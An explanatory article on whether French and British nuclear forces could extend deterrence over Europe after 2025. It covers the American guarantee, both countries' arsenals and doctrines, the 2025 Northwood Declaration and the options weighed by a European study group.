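# French and British nuclear deterrence for Europe after 2025

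## Nuclear guarantees for Europe before 2025

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) allies the United States and Canada with most of Europe. France and the United Kingdom are its only European members with nuclear weapons of their own. The other European members have relied since the early Cold War on American nuclear weapons to deter first the Soviet Union and then Russia. Early in 2025, several European governments began to discuss openly whether French and British forces could take over some or all of that protection. The ideas in that discussion date from the Cold War. The French and British arsenals are both much smaller than Russia's.

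### Deterrence at home and abroad

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by threatening a response that would harm it more than the attack could benefit it. Let G be what the attacker hopes to gain, C the damage retaliation would do, and p the attacker's own estimate of the probability of retaliation. Attacking makes no sense if p × C is larger than G. No government decides on war quite like this, but the calculation shows why a small arsenal can deter a large one. If C is the loss of Moscow and St Petersburg, p × C outweighs most things an attacker could win, even when p is modest. French governments have long reasoned this way. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a June 2026 brochure from the French Ministry of Armed Forces, rejects any attempt to match other powers' arsenals and requires only that French weapons be able to do damage out of all proportion to an aggressor's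 gains.

Deterrence depends on what the adversary believes. *Mind the Deterrence Gap* (Bunde, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a report by a group of nuclear specialists, divides credibility into will and capability. The adversary has to believe that the other side's leaders are ready to use their weapons, and that the weapons and the chain of command would still work when the order came.

A state's nuclear capability is vulnerable to a disarming strike, a first attack meant to destroy so much of its nuclear force that it cannot retaliate effectively. Missiles in silos are the easiest targets because they stay in known places. A single attacking missile that carries several separately aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos, according to *World nuclear forces*, a chapter by Kristensen and Korda (2026) in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute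 (SIPRI). To deter such an attack, a state needs to be capable of a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that have survived the first. States usually rely for this on missile submarines, nuclear-powered boats that carry nuclear ballistic missiles and can stay under water for months. With one such boat at sea, a state can retaliate even after losing every weapon it had on land, as long as the enemy cannot find the boat.

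Extended deterrence is a nuclear power's threat to use its weapons in defence of another country. The difficulty is whether the protector would be willing to carry out the threat. A state that has just suffered a nuclear attack has little left to protect by holding back, but a protector whose own cities are still standing would put them at risk by firing. During the Cold War, Europeans asked whether the United States would really risk New York for Hamburg. In the sum above, p is therefore lower, while C is unchanged.

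Bunde and colleagues point out that the protector must both convince the adversary and reassure the ally, who is often harder to satisfy. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, said that a five per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took ninety-five per cent to reassure the Europeans. Much of what the United States has done in Europe since then makes more sense as an effort to provide that extra reassurance than as preparation for fighting a war.

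### How the American guarantee works

Most of the American weapons behind the guarantee are kept far from Europe. They belong to the strategic forces, which can strike Russia from the United States or the open ocean and consist of 400 land-based missiles, 14 missile submarines and about 65 nuclear-capable bombers. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 about 1,370 warheads were deployed on land- and submarine-based missiles and about 300 more were at bomber bases. NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept calls the alliance's strategic nuclear forces, particularly those of the United States, "the supreme guarantee" of its security.

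The size and variety of these forces affect the answer to the New York question. Bunde and colleagues argue that the United States can plausibly threaten a limited nuclear strike without accepting its own destruction as inevitable, because it has many kinds of weapon to choose from and could destroy much of what Russia had left if the war escalated. A smaller nuclear power is less able to make such a threat plausibly. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on what Russian leaders would believe in a crisis that has never happened.

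The United States also keeps nuclear bombs in Europe itself. Kristensen and Korda estimate that there are 100 to 120, on six or seven airbases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. Italy probably has the most, with 30 to 45 according to the estimates that Bunde and colleagues use, followed by Türkiye with 20 to 30. Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands have 10 to 15 each. All the bombs are now B61-12s, which have an adjustable yield of 0.3 to 50 kilotons (one kiloton equals the blast of 1,000 tonnes of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb was about 15). A guided tail makes the B61-12 more accurate than the bombs it replaced, so a smaller explosion can destroy the same target.

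Under nuclear sharing, allied aircraft would deliver some of these bombs. Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands keep aircraft and crews for the task, and Greece and Türkiye take part on a contingency basis. Other allies support the mission with conventional aircraft. In peacetime the US Air Force has custody of the bombs. An ally can veto the use of its own aircraft and crews, but it cannot use the bombs on its own. The UK government's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent* (August 2026) says that British pilots would fly the jets Britain is buying for this mission, and that the American bombs on board would remain under US control.

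The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from giving nuclear weapons to other states. NATO members say that nuclear sharing complies with the treaty because the United States keeps the warheads in peacetime and would consider handing them over only after a war had begun. A minority of states dispute this interpretation, and Bunde and colleagues expect the criticism to grow if more countries join the sharing arrangements.

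Allies discuss nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group, to which every NATO member except France belongs. Governments without nuclear weapons can hear and question American plans there, but the group gives them no power to launch weapons. It supports the guarantee mostly through habit. Officials from both sides of the Atlantic have planned and exercised together for decades, and an American president who wanted to end this would have much to dismantle. The American troops in Europe also support the guarantee. An attack on a country where they serve would probably kill Americans in the first days, which makes it harder for the United States to stand aside. Bunde and colleagues doubt that the nuclear promise would stay credible if those conventional forces left.

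### The French and British forces

The table compares the French and British arsenals with those of the United States and Russia. The figures are Kristensen and Korda's January 2026 estimates. A dash means the row covers only France and Britain.

| | France | Britain | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 290 | 225 | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| The same plus retired warheads | 370 | 225 | 5,042 | 5,420 |
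| Missile submarines | 4 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Boats normally on patrol | at least 1 | at least 1 | – | – |
| Missiles per boat (maximum) | 16 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Air-launched nuclear missiles | about 50 | none | – | – |
| Who can order use | president | prime minister | president | president, with a second signature |

France and Britain together have 515 warheads, less than an eighth of Russia's stockpile. The Russian total is the least certain of the four totals. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) also gives 4,400, but the same researchers did both counts, so this is not an independent check. US Strategic Command, which is the headquarters for American nuclear forces, put the total at about 4,600 in March 2026. About 1,800 of the Russian warheads are for shorter-range weapons, which could reach Europe but not America. Neither France nor Britain has a comparable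 number of such warheads. The second signature in the table would come from the Russian defence minister or the chief of the general staff.

The totals for the European forces also overstate how much is ready at any moment. Each country owns four missile submarines but keeps one in long maintenance, so it has missiles for only three. France has three sets of 16 M51 missiles, according to the government's *Dossier préparatoire au discours du Président de la République* (2026), and two more boats can join the one on patrol at short notice. Kristensen and Korda count 240 warheads for these missiles, or about 80 for a full boat. A British boat on patrol carries about 40. If a surprise attack destroyed every other boat in port and every aircraft on the ground, the two countries would have about 120 warheads left between them, each with a yield of 100 kilotons or more. Those warheads could destroy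 many cities, but there would be far too few to destroy Russia's remaining nuclear forces.

Britain can deliver nuclear weapons only with American-made Trident missiles, which it draws from a pool shared with the US Navy and arms with British-built warheads. About 120 of its 225 warheads are available for use. The other 105 are in storage, including some retired warheads that Britain will probably bring back. In 2021 the government raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 and stopped publishing how many warheads it deploys.

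Keeping one submarine always at sea has become a strain for the Royal Navy. Patrols have grown from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 in recent years because of delays in refitting the ageing Vanguard-class submarines. Kristensen and Korda link the longer patrols to errors, accidents and personnel problems. Britain's last successful Trident test launch was more than a decade ago. An attempt in 2024 failed, though the fault was in test equipment on the missile's first stage.

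France also has about 50 Rafale fighters that can each carry one ASMPA-R, a supersonic nuclear cruise missile with a range of perhaps 500 or 600 kilometres. Tanker aircraft can refuel the fighters in flight. Forty fly from bases on land, and the other ten can operate from the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, which does not normally have the missiles on board. Aircraft are more vulnerable than submarines, but they are better suited to sending a signal, because an adversary can see them being armed or moved and the president can call them back after take-off.

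French totals changed little for years. In 2015 President François Hollande announced that France had 300 warheads, 48 submarine missiles and 54 cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. The estimate of 290 warheads is close to his figure. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced an increase and said France would stop publishing figures. Until then, according to the Arms Control Association's *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*, neither France nor Britain kept nuclear weapons in another country, so an ally that wanted them on its territory had to host American ones.

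### A force for NATO and a force for France

Britain and France drew opposite lessons from the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure forced them to abandon a joint invasion of Egypt. Britain tied its nuclear force more closely to the United States, while France set out to avoid depending on any other country.

The British arrangement dates from December 1962, when Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met President John F. Kennedy at Nassau. Kennedy agreed to sell Britain the Polaris missile, Trident's predecessor, on the condition that the British force was at least nominally a NATO one, according to The New Arab's *Polaris and the history of Britain's nuclear weapons* (2016). Macmillan obtained an exception that allowed Britain to withdraw the force when "supreme national interests" were at stake. From May 1963 NATO's supreme commander in Europe chose the targets for Britain's Vulcan and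 Victor bombers, subject to that exception, according to *The Official History of the UK Strategic Nuclear Deterrent*. Other British bombers carried American weapons under dual-key arrangements, which resembled nuclear sharing and required the consent of both governments.

Submarines later replaced the bombers and took over their commitment to NATO. According to SIPRI, the submarines had two target lists from the 1960s, one from NATO and one national. NATO's list had more than 18,500 entries during the Cold War, most of which had to be assigned to American weapons. The national list followed the "Moscow criterion", which required that Britain be able to destroy the Soviet capital on its own.

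Britain's missiles are assigned to NATO, but NATO has never been able to fire them. Only the prime minister can authorise their use, even as part of a NATO response, according to the UK government's *UK Nuclear Deterrence Policy Booklet*, and a senior deputy must help transmit the order to the submarine. British governments are deliberately vague about when, how and on what scale they would use nuclear weapons. They say they would consider using them only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, which explicitly includes the defence of NATO allies.

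French doctrine has come mostly from presidents' speeches, starting with one by Charles de Gaulle in November 1959. The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. France belongs to NATO but takes no part in its nuclear planning and has no seat in its Nuclear Planning Group. French nuclear weapons protect the country's vital interests, which successive governments have refused to define exactly because an aggressor who knew the limits could act freely just short of them.

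If an adversary misjudged where France drew the line and attacked, the president could order a single nuclear strike as a warning. The French Ministry of Armed Forces calls this option unique and not repeatable. The strike would be meant to shock the attacker into stopping, not to win a battle, and would be backed by the threat of France's full nuclear force. French doctrine therefore does not provide for a graduated nuclear campaign, in which the two sides might trade limited strikes. This suits a country that has few warheads and could not tolerate its territory becoming a battlefield, but it leaves the president fewer steps between doing nothing and threatening to use the full force.

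French governments have hinted for half a century that France's vital interests include its neighbours. The 1972 defence white paper said that the limits of those interests were necessarily blurred and that France lived in a web of interests extending beyond its borders. Nicolas Sarkozy said in 2008 that French nuclear forces were, simply by existing, a key element of Europe's security. This vagueness is supposed to worry Moscow, but it also meant that allies such as Estonia and Poland could not know whether France's vital interests covered them, and France had not promised that they did.

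NATO nevertheless saw this independence as useful. In the 1974 Ottawa declaration, the allies recognised that the British and French forces had a deterrent role of their own, and in 2016 they explained that separate centres of decision complicate an adversary's calculations. Even if Russian leaders felt sure that an American president would back down, they would still have to guess what Britain and France would do. This is a sound argument for having three centres rather than one. It is a much weaker guide to how well Britain and France would deter an adversary without the United States, since for most allies their forces had only ever been an addition to the American one.

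### Chequers, Lancaster House and the offer of 2020

The British and French nuclear forces had little to do with each other until the 1990s. *Northwood Declaration*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, traces the change to the American decision to cancel a nuclear test that Britain had planned in Nevada, which led London to look to Paris for information and technical support. In 1995, at Chequers, the British prime minister's country house, the two governments declared that they could not imagine a situation in which the vital interests of one were threatened without those of the other also being threatened. The declaration did not commit either country to a particular response, and it did not cover the rest of Europe.

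The Lancaster House treaties of 2010 added practical cooperation between Britain and France. Both countries had given up nuclear tests, so each had to use experiments and computer simulations to check that its warheads would still work. Under a programme named Teutates, they agreed to share the costly equipment for this, such as radiography machines and detectors, while each kept control of its own experiments and designs. The cooperation gave British and French weapons scientists a reason to trust one another. It did not cover patrols, targets or decisions on using nuclear weapons.

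In a speech on 7 February 2020 at the École de guerre, the French staff college in Paris, Macron said that France's vital interests had a European dimension. He offered any interested partner a strategic dialogue on the role of French nuclear weapons in Europe's security. He did not offer partners a share in the decision to use the weapons or name any country that they would protect.

Few governments accepted Macron's offer of a dialogue on nuclear deterrence. The United States already kept nuclear bombs in Europe, consulted allies through NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and had a far larger arsenal than France. In return, the allies had to provide little beyond some aircraft and airbases. France was proposing only talks, and a government that seemed too eager for them might have given the United States a reason to do less.

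## First offers and the Northwood Declaration, February to December 2025

The allies' reasons for ignoring Macron's 2020 offer looked weaker within weeks of Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025. His administration began talking directly to Russia about the war in Ukraine. On 14 February Vice President J.D. Vance gave such a confrontational speech at the Munich Security Conference that Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said the Americans were trying to pick a fight. Two weeks later Trump and Vance quarrelled with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in front of the cameras and told him to leave the White House. On 6 March Trump said of NATO allies that spent too little on defence, "If they don't pay, I'm not going to defend them" (Liang, *Leaders Discuss European Extended Deterrence*, 2025).

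None of these remarks changed the weapons behind the American guarantee. Jim Stokes, NATO's director of nuclear policy, told a conference in Prague in June 2025 that the American nuclear commitment was not changing at all, according to *UK to Purchase F-35As and Join NATO Nuclear Mission* (Kroepke and Kuramitsu, 2025). But the allies doubted the president's will to defend them. Trump had made protection conditional on payment, and officials could do little to reassure the allies because the president would make the decision in a crisis.

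### Merz's call and Macron's answer

Friedrich Merz, the conservative leader who would soon become Germany's chancellor, responded on 21 February, two days before the German election. He told the broadcaster ZDF that Germany should ask Britain and France whether "nuclear sharing, or at least nuclear security" from them could also apply to Germany, in the translation used in CSIS's *Can France and the United Kingdom Replace the U.S. Nuclear Umbrella?* The request mattered because Germany was among the countries most invested in the existing arrangement, under which it hosts American nuclear bombs and trains its own pilots to drop them.

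Merz soon narrowed his request. In a radio interview on 9 March, he said the talks should be about supplementing the American nuclear shield, which Germany wanted to keep (The Japan Times, 2025). He also ruled out German nuclear weapons because of the country's treaty obligations. He had good reason to present the talks as a supplement, because appearing to seek a replacement might have hastened the American departure he feared.

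Macron had already replied in a televised address on 5 March. According to the Élysée's transcript, *Adresse aux Français* (2025), he said the United States had changed its position on the war, was supporting Ukraine less and was leaving doubt about what would come next. He wanted to believe that the Americans would stay at Europe's side, but said Europeans had to be ready if they did not. He had decided to open a strategic debate on protecting France's allies on the continent with its nuclear weapons, in answer to what he called the historic appeal of the future German chancellor. He said the decision to use the weapons would stay with the French president whatever happened.

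Macron was now raising the possibility of protecting Europe with French nuclear weapons. In 2020 he had made a vaguer offer to discuss their role in Europe's security. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London notes in *The Northwood Declaration* (August 2025) that French governments had long been wary of extended deterrence, which they saw as something for distant great powers. But Macron only opened a debate, and he did not take up Merz's suggestion of sharing. The next day his defence minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that sharing French weapons was not part of the offer.

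Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, showed interest within two days. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, mocked the offer as a promise to protect everyone with "three or four nuclear bombs". The British government did not answer Merz in public. Its missiles were assigned to NATO, so it could argue that Germany already had the protection Merz was asking about.

On 13 May Macron went further, telling the television channel TF1 that France was ready to discuss basing its nuclear-armed aircraft in other European countries. He compared the idea to the American bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy and Türkiye. According to AFP's *France 'ready' to discuss deploying nuclear-armed planes in Europe* (2025), he set three conditions: France would not pay for the security of others, the deployments could not take away from what France itself needed, and the final decision would remain with the president.

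These conditions may have reassured French voters, but they left allies with questions. If France would not pay, the host countries would presumably have to, and Macron did not say whether they would pay for missiles as well as hangars and fuel. France would also have found it hard to protect its own defences, because it had so few nuclear cruise missiles and aircraft to carry them. Any aircraft it sent to Germany or Poland would be missing from a French base unless it built more. Macron had announced a $1.7 billion expansion of the air base at Luxeuil for new Rafales and hypersonic missiles, but those were due only by 2035.

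Macron's condition that the French president would decide whether to use the weapons was similar to the existing arrangement for the American bombs in Germany, which an American president would decide whether to use. But a host country could not veto their use by withholding its own aircraft and crews, as Germany can, because Macron was proposing to send French ones.

In the same interview, Macron said that he had stayed ambiguous about France's vital interests, like all his predecessors (translation by Cormarie and Galleri, 2025, in *Can France Overcome Its Own Nuclear Doctrine?*). He promised to define a framework for the talks in the following weeks and months, but did not present one until March 2026. Fayet (2026), a specialist at the French institute Ifri, writes that Macron's offers had been vague until then and had left allies with many questions and doubts, notably about how to get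 beyond dialogue.

### British jets for American bombs

While France was offering Europeans an addition to American protection, Britain decided to take a larger part in the American system. On 24 June 2025, as a NATO summit opened in The Hague, the British government announced that it would buy at least 12 F-35A fighters and join NATO's nuclear mission. The F-35A can carry the American B61-12 nuclear bomb, unlike the F-35B, the short take-off version that Britain already flies. The Royal Air Force (RAF) will base the new jets at Marham in eastern England, where it kept its own nuclear bombs until it retired them in 1998. Since then Britain has had nuclear weapons only on submarines.

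The purchase was meant to fill a gap in the British arsenal. Chatham House's *The UK purchase of F35As increases reliance on US systems* (2025) explains the concern that Russia might use a low-yield nuclear weapon against Britain, believing that a prime minister would consider Trident, with its much larger warheads, too extreme a response. In theory, a smaller bomb would make a British response more believable. Chatham House is not persuaded, because even a small nuclear explosion would be an enormous escalation with consequences for whoever caused it. It also points out that Marham is much further west than the other bases for these aircraft, so NATO would probably not use the British jets first, though they would add some redundancy to the mission.

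More important for Europe, the United States would control the bombs. A British prime minister can order a Trident launch without asking the American president, but could not order the use of a B61-12. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, accepted that buying the F-35As did not expand Britain's independent deterrent, the UK Defence Journal reported. The aircraft strengthen the American guarantee but could not replace any part of it, because they would have no nuclear role if an American president refused to use nuclear weapons for Europe.

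Britain chose to buy the American jets sixteen days before signing a nuclear declaration with France. Chatham House suggests that Britain may have intended to bind itself closer to the United States, since British governments have long tried to stay close to Washington when the relationship looks shaky. CSIS describes a dual strategy of strengthening relations with both nuclear allies. These explanations are compatible. OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, reports in *France and the United Kingdom* (2025) that Britain relies on facilities in the United States to store and maintain its Trident missiles. A quarrel with Washington would therefore put at risk the force that Britain was about to coordinate with France, and buying American jets made a quarrel less likely.

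The jets are years away. John Healey, then defence secretary, told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that 12 F-35As would replace 12 F-35Bs in the next order of 27, and that he expected deliveries to start before the end of the decade, UK Defence Journal reported. That October, Parliament's spending watchdog found that ministers did not know when the aircraft would be able to carry nuclear weapons or what the project would cost, according to The Independent's *Ministry of Defence still unclear on cost of RAF nuclear jet plan*. In July 2026 Britain was still working out the size of the fleet and its refuelling needs, according to Aviation Week's *UK Still Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission*. *UK claims “expanding” F-35 fleet but no new fighters until 2030s* (Thomas, 2026) reported a further delay in deliveries the same month.

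### What the Northwood Declaration promises

Macron and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, issued the declaration on 10 July 2025 at Northwood, a military headquarters north-west of London. It is a joint statement of five paragraphs, not a treaty. Most of it restates older positions, but two sentences were new.

In the declaration, the leaders describe their nuclear forces as "independent, but can be coordinated". IISS points out that Britain had never publicly considered such coordination with any country except the United States, and that France had never publicly said it could coordinate its nuclear forces with anyone. Kippen (2025), in *UK-French Nuclear Cooperation in a New Nuclear Age*, asks whether the two countries were committing themselves to coordinate or only acknowledging that they could. The declaration partly answers this two paragraphs later, where the leaders say that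 they have decided to deepen their cooperation and coordination and will set up a group to direct it. They committed themselves to working on coordination in peacetime, but not to using their nuclear forces together in a war.

In the other new sentence, the leaders agreed that they saw "no extreme threat to Europe that would not prompt a response" by both countries. This means that Britain and France would both respond to any extreme threat to Europe. The statement is strong, but almost every term in it is undefined. "Europe" could mean the European members of NATO, the European Union or the whole continent, including Ukraine. The leaders did not explain what makes a threat extreme, so each government would have to judge that for itself. They also left open whether they would respond jointly or separately, and with what weapons.

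The declaration therefore does not promise a nuclear response. It comes closest in stating that British and French nuclear weapons exist to deter the most extreme threats to the two nations and their vital interests. Allard (2025), in *Reading between the lines of the new France-UK nuclear entente*, connects that sentence with the one about Europe and concludes that Britain has declared its nuclear forces a protection against extreme threats to Europe. Russian planners may make the same connection, and the leaders may have wanted them to, but the text does not make it. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) is more careful in *France, UK to Coordinate on Nuclear Deterrence*, finding nothing automatic about nuclear use in the declaration, only an additional signal that such use is possible. IISS expects the two countries to meet major non-nuclear threats with a joint non-nuclear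 response.

The table compares the declaration with the one that the two governments made at Chequers thirty years earlier.

| | Chequers, 1995 | Northwood, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered | Britain and France | Britain, France and Europe |
| Vital interests | a threat to one country's is a threat to the other's | the same |
| Promise to respond | none | both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe |
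| Promise of nuclear use | none | none |
| Nuclear forces | no statement on coordination | independent, but can be coordinated |

At Northwood the two governments repeated the Chequers description of their vital interests and added a promise to act against extreme threats to Europe, a much larger area than Chequers had covered. But they did not say that such a threat would also threaten their vital interests. This omission matters most for France, which reserves its nuclear weapons for those interests, so the declaration did not settle whether French nuclear weapons protected Estonia or Poland.

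Northwood was nevertheless a larger step for France than for Britain, as PISM argues. British governments had already said they would consider using nuclear weapons to defend NATO allies, whereas French governments had only hinted at it. France accepted no new role in NATO's nuclear planning. The leaders say their forces contribute to the alliance's security, but Kippen finds no suggestion that France will coordinate with NATO's policies and plans.

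The next day, John Healey set out the British government's understanding in a written statement to Parliament, *Lancaster House 2.0* (2025). He said that an adversary threatening the two countries' vital interests "could be confronted by the combined strength" of their nuclear forces. In November 2026 British and French officials used almost the same sentence but replaced "could" with "would". They may have meant to make the threat firmer, or may have drafted it less carefully. Both versions concern threats to Britain and France, and neither mentions the rest of Europe.

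### What coordination could involve

Submarine patrols are an obvious place for France and Britain to begin cooperating, because each always has at least one boat at sea. The two navies already have technical measures to keep their submarines apart, adopted after two collided in 2009. They could also coordinate port calls, share intelligence, protect each other's boats until they reach deep water, and track the Russian forces that hunt them.

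In a crisis, France and Britain could send out extra submarines at the same time. France put more than one to sea when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. If each country sent out a second boat, the number of warheads that could survive an attack on their ports would double from roughly 120. But coordination cannot make more submarines available, and the Royal Navy already struggles to keep one on patrol.

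Coordination could also help with signalling, the use of visible preparations or public statements to show an adversary that a country is becoming readier to use nuclear weapons. If France armed its Rafales while Britain did nothing, Russian leaders might conclude that the two governments disagreed. Agreeing beforehand on alert levels and submarine departures would reduce that risk. Such an agreement is more urgent because France has the option of a single nuclear warning strike. A British prime minister would want to know before the strike whether France expected Britain to threaten retaliation too, and what both would do if Russia carried on.

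Healey told Parliament that the two countries would strengthen their ability to make joint decisions if needed. Each leader would keep sole authority over his country's weapons, so a joint decision would require both to agree. Officials can prepare for one by practising together and setting up secure communications. PISM suggests that they could also exchange lists of targets. IISS considers complementary strike plans the highest degree of cooperation. Each country would keep its national plan, but they would also have a shared one, which could divide targets between them to avoid duplication. This would be valuable because both arsenals are small. PISM warns, however, that France might regard joint planning of nuclear operations as a threat to its independence.

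Cooperation is most advanced in research. The two countries already share Epure, the X-ray facility in France that they built under the Teutates programme. PISM proposes that they also study threats to their forces together, such as cyberattacks. It also raises the possibility of Britain one day acquiring an air-launched nuclear missile based on French technology. Unlike the F-35A, such a missile would give a prime minister an option smaller than Trident that did not depend on an American president. Britain and France considered developing one together at the end of the Cold War, but ended up building only conventional missiles together.

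Britain's ties to the United States would complicate this work. CSIS notes that the American and British parts of Britain's nuclear systems are difficult to separate, and that any cooperation involving American components would require careful coordination with Washington. France makes its own nuclear systems, so it does not have this problem.

### The Nuclear Steering Group

The new UK–France Nuclear Steering Group gives political direction to all this work. The French presidency and the British Cabinet Office lead it, so its senior officials work close to the two people who can order the use of nuclear weapons. The two countries have discussed nuclear policy and doctrine in a Joint Nuclear Commission since 1992, and their armed forces hold separate talks, according to Allard. The Steering Group also covers capabilities and operations. It has no authority to order the use of nuclear weapons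 and, unlike NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, does not include countries that lack them.

The group first met in Paris on 10 December 2025. The UK government's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration* (2025) lists senior military personnel and officials from the defence and foreign ministries among those present. They discussed European security, how to coordinate their forces and how to strengthen deterrence. The British government said the participants had confirmed their ambition to cooperate, but it announced no specific decisions.

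The participants also observed Operation Poker, an exercise held four times a year in which the French air force simulates a large nuclear raid. France had never before given foreign officials access to it. Italy had contributed a tanker aircraft to a French nuclear exercise in 2022, though reportedly for operational rather than political reasons, according to IISS. Letting the British watch was a sign of trust, since they could see how France organises such a raid.

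Ten months later, British crews took part in a French nuclear exercise for the first time. On 20 and 21 October 2026, Rafales took off from Saint-Dizier in eastern France and simulated a nuclear strike over the Mediterranean while RAF Typhoon fighters escorted them. The exercise, called Rummy, did not involve nuclear weapons, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026).

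The Steering Group has since met in London, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026), which was published on 10 November 2026 but does not give the date of the meeting or say how many others there had been. The participants praised the October exercise and welcomed France's plan for forward deterrence, under which allies would join French nuclear exercises and temporarily host French nuclear-capable aircraft. They also agreed to expand technical cooperation and to start using each other's national trials facilities. Each country would now open some of its own sites to the other, which went beyond sharing the equipment at Epure.

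### Reasons for doubt

The Northwood Declaration can be read as mostly an agreement between Britain and France to hold more meetings. It added no warheads and named no ally that the two countries would protect with their existing ones. Other European governments cannot check what the Steering Group has arranged. Kippen writes that most NATO members will have to rely on confidence, or "blind faith", that Britain has achieved some alignment with French planning. IISS is unsure whether Russian leaders take the declaration seriously, because they tend to see the British nuclear force as an extension of the American one.

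Kippen replies that the vagueness may help to deter Russia, for the same reason that NATO has long valued separate centres of decision. This is plausible, but vagueness does little to reassure the allies, who by Denis Healey's reckoning need far more convincing than the Russians. CSIS therefore calls it a double-edged sword and recommends that Britain and France explain their intentions to allies in private.

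The exercises are a stronger answer to the sceptics. In August 2025 the IISS expected that joint exercises would probably leave out nuclear air forces, because the RAF's nuclear weapons would be under American control. Fourteen months later, RAF Typhoons joined an exercise with French nuclear air forces as escorts, a role that required no British nuclear weapons. In a real operation, escorts could help the Rafales get within range of their targets, and British crews would share the danger. Britain would find it harder to stay out of a French nuclear operation if its own pilots were flying in it, but it could still refuse to send them, and one exercise does not show what a prime minister would do in a crisis.

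The cooperation also depends on who governs. IISS warns that a nationalist government in either country could downgrade it before the end of the decade. CSIS suggests making the cooperation part of normal military and civil service careers so that it is more likely to survive a change of leaders.

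## Whether two small arsenals could replace the American guarantee against Russia

In February 2026, two months after the Nuclear Steering Group first met, the European Nuclear Study Group published *Mind the Deterrence Gap* (Bunde et al.) for the Munich Security Conference. The group of eleven specialists, which had held workshops since February 2024, assessed five options for Europe if American protection failed and found no good one. It judged each option by its credibility and its feasibility, meaning whether European governments could pay for it, reconcile it with their treaties and win support for it at home. These criteria often conflict because the forces most likely to deter Russia are also the hardest to afford and agree on.

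### The study group's five options

The group considers continued reliance on the United States the most credible and feasible choice in the short term. No other option offers comparable forces or decades of joint planning, and this one is cheap for Europeans. The United States spends about $850 billion a year on defence, a tenth of it on nuclear forces, while France and Britain each spend only single-digit billions on theirs. The main weakness of this option is political. In January 2026 Trump again said he intended to take over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally, and Bunde and colleagues fear that a future administration could demand concessions, even territory, in return for protection. They think the guarantee is more likely to lose credibility gradually than to break suddenly, which would leave European governments without a clear signal to start paying for an alternative.

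The group's verdict on enlarging the French and British roles depends on whether the United States stays. A larger contribution alongside the Americans would need little new nuclear spending and create no new nuclear powers. To take over from the Americans, France and Britain would have to expand their forces massively or persuade their allies that they would sacrifice their own countries for Europe. The group thinks both governments lack the weapons and the will for this. Britain's dependence on American missiles is another obstacle. Freedman (2025), in *Europe’s Nuclear Deterrent*, estimates that Britain would face difficulties about six months after a break with Washington. Britain would therefore be struggling to maintain its own force when Europe most needed it as a replacement.

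A common European bomb is an old idea. In 1967 Edward Heath, later Britain's prime minister, suggested holding the British and French forces in trusteeship for Europe. In June 2025 Jens Spahn, who leads Merz's party in the German parliament, called for a debate on an independent European nuclear umbrella. In theory a common bomb would remove the main weakness of extended deterrence, because a European authority responsible for both Tallinn and Paris would be defending its own territory if it defended either city.

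A common European deterrent would require agreement on who could order its use. Bunde and colleagues expect paralysis if national leaders had to vote, even under majority rule. A single European official could decide quickly, but France and Britain would have to give up control of their weapons, which neither is willing to do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would also forbid the transfer unless Europe became a federal state. The British government argued in 1968 that such a state could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members if it controlled all its own defence and foreign policy. Bunde and colleagues call a common deterrent unrealistic in the near term and doubt that governments would attempt one without a shock such as an American withdrawal from NATO.

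New national programmes have a similar appeal, because a country's threat to defend itself is easier to believe than a promise to defend an ally. In a December 2024 poll, 49 per cent of Poles wanted their country to work on its own nuclear weapons. But a new nuclear power would need years to build a force that could survive an attack, and until then Russia would have a reason to strike first. Carnegie India (2025) adds that other European countries and the United States would then have to decide whether to protect the newcomer. Poland lacks nuclear material and the plants to make it. Germany has the industry, but it renounced nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and in the 1990 treaty that prepared its reunification. Bunde and colleagues consider national programmes plausible only in extreme circumstances, though they see some diplomatic value in keeping the technical ability to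 start one.

The last option is to rely on conventional forces alone. The group estimates that Europe might need 15,000 long-range missiles to threaten Russia with enough damage to deter it, along with larger armies and defence budgets well above 5 per cent of GDP. Even then, Russia could seize territory and threaten a limited nuclear strike to keep it. The group therefore thinks conventional forces can support nuclear deterrence but not replace it.

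It advises keeping the American guarantee while strengthening the French and British contribution and preparing for an American departure. Officials from the countries nearest Russia largely agreed. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, welcomed more European investment in the two arsenals but called replacing American deterrence unrealistic for now, according to AFP's *European debate over nuclear weapons gains pace* (2026). *Rebuilding the ladder*, from Britain's Council on Geostrategy, calls fears of American abandonment exaggerated because Washington has done nothing to revoke its nuclear commitment.

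### What the warheads would have to do

Whether France and Britain could take over depends on the task. Assume for now that neither side has a decisive advantage in artificial intelligence.

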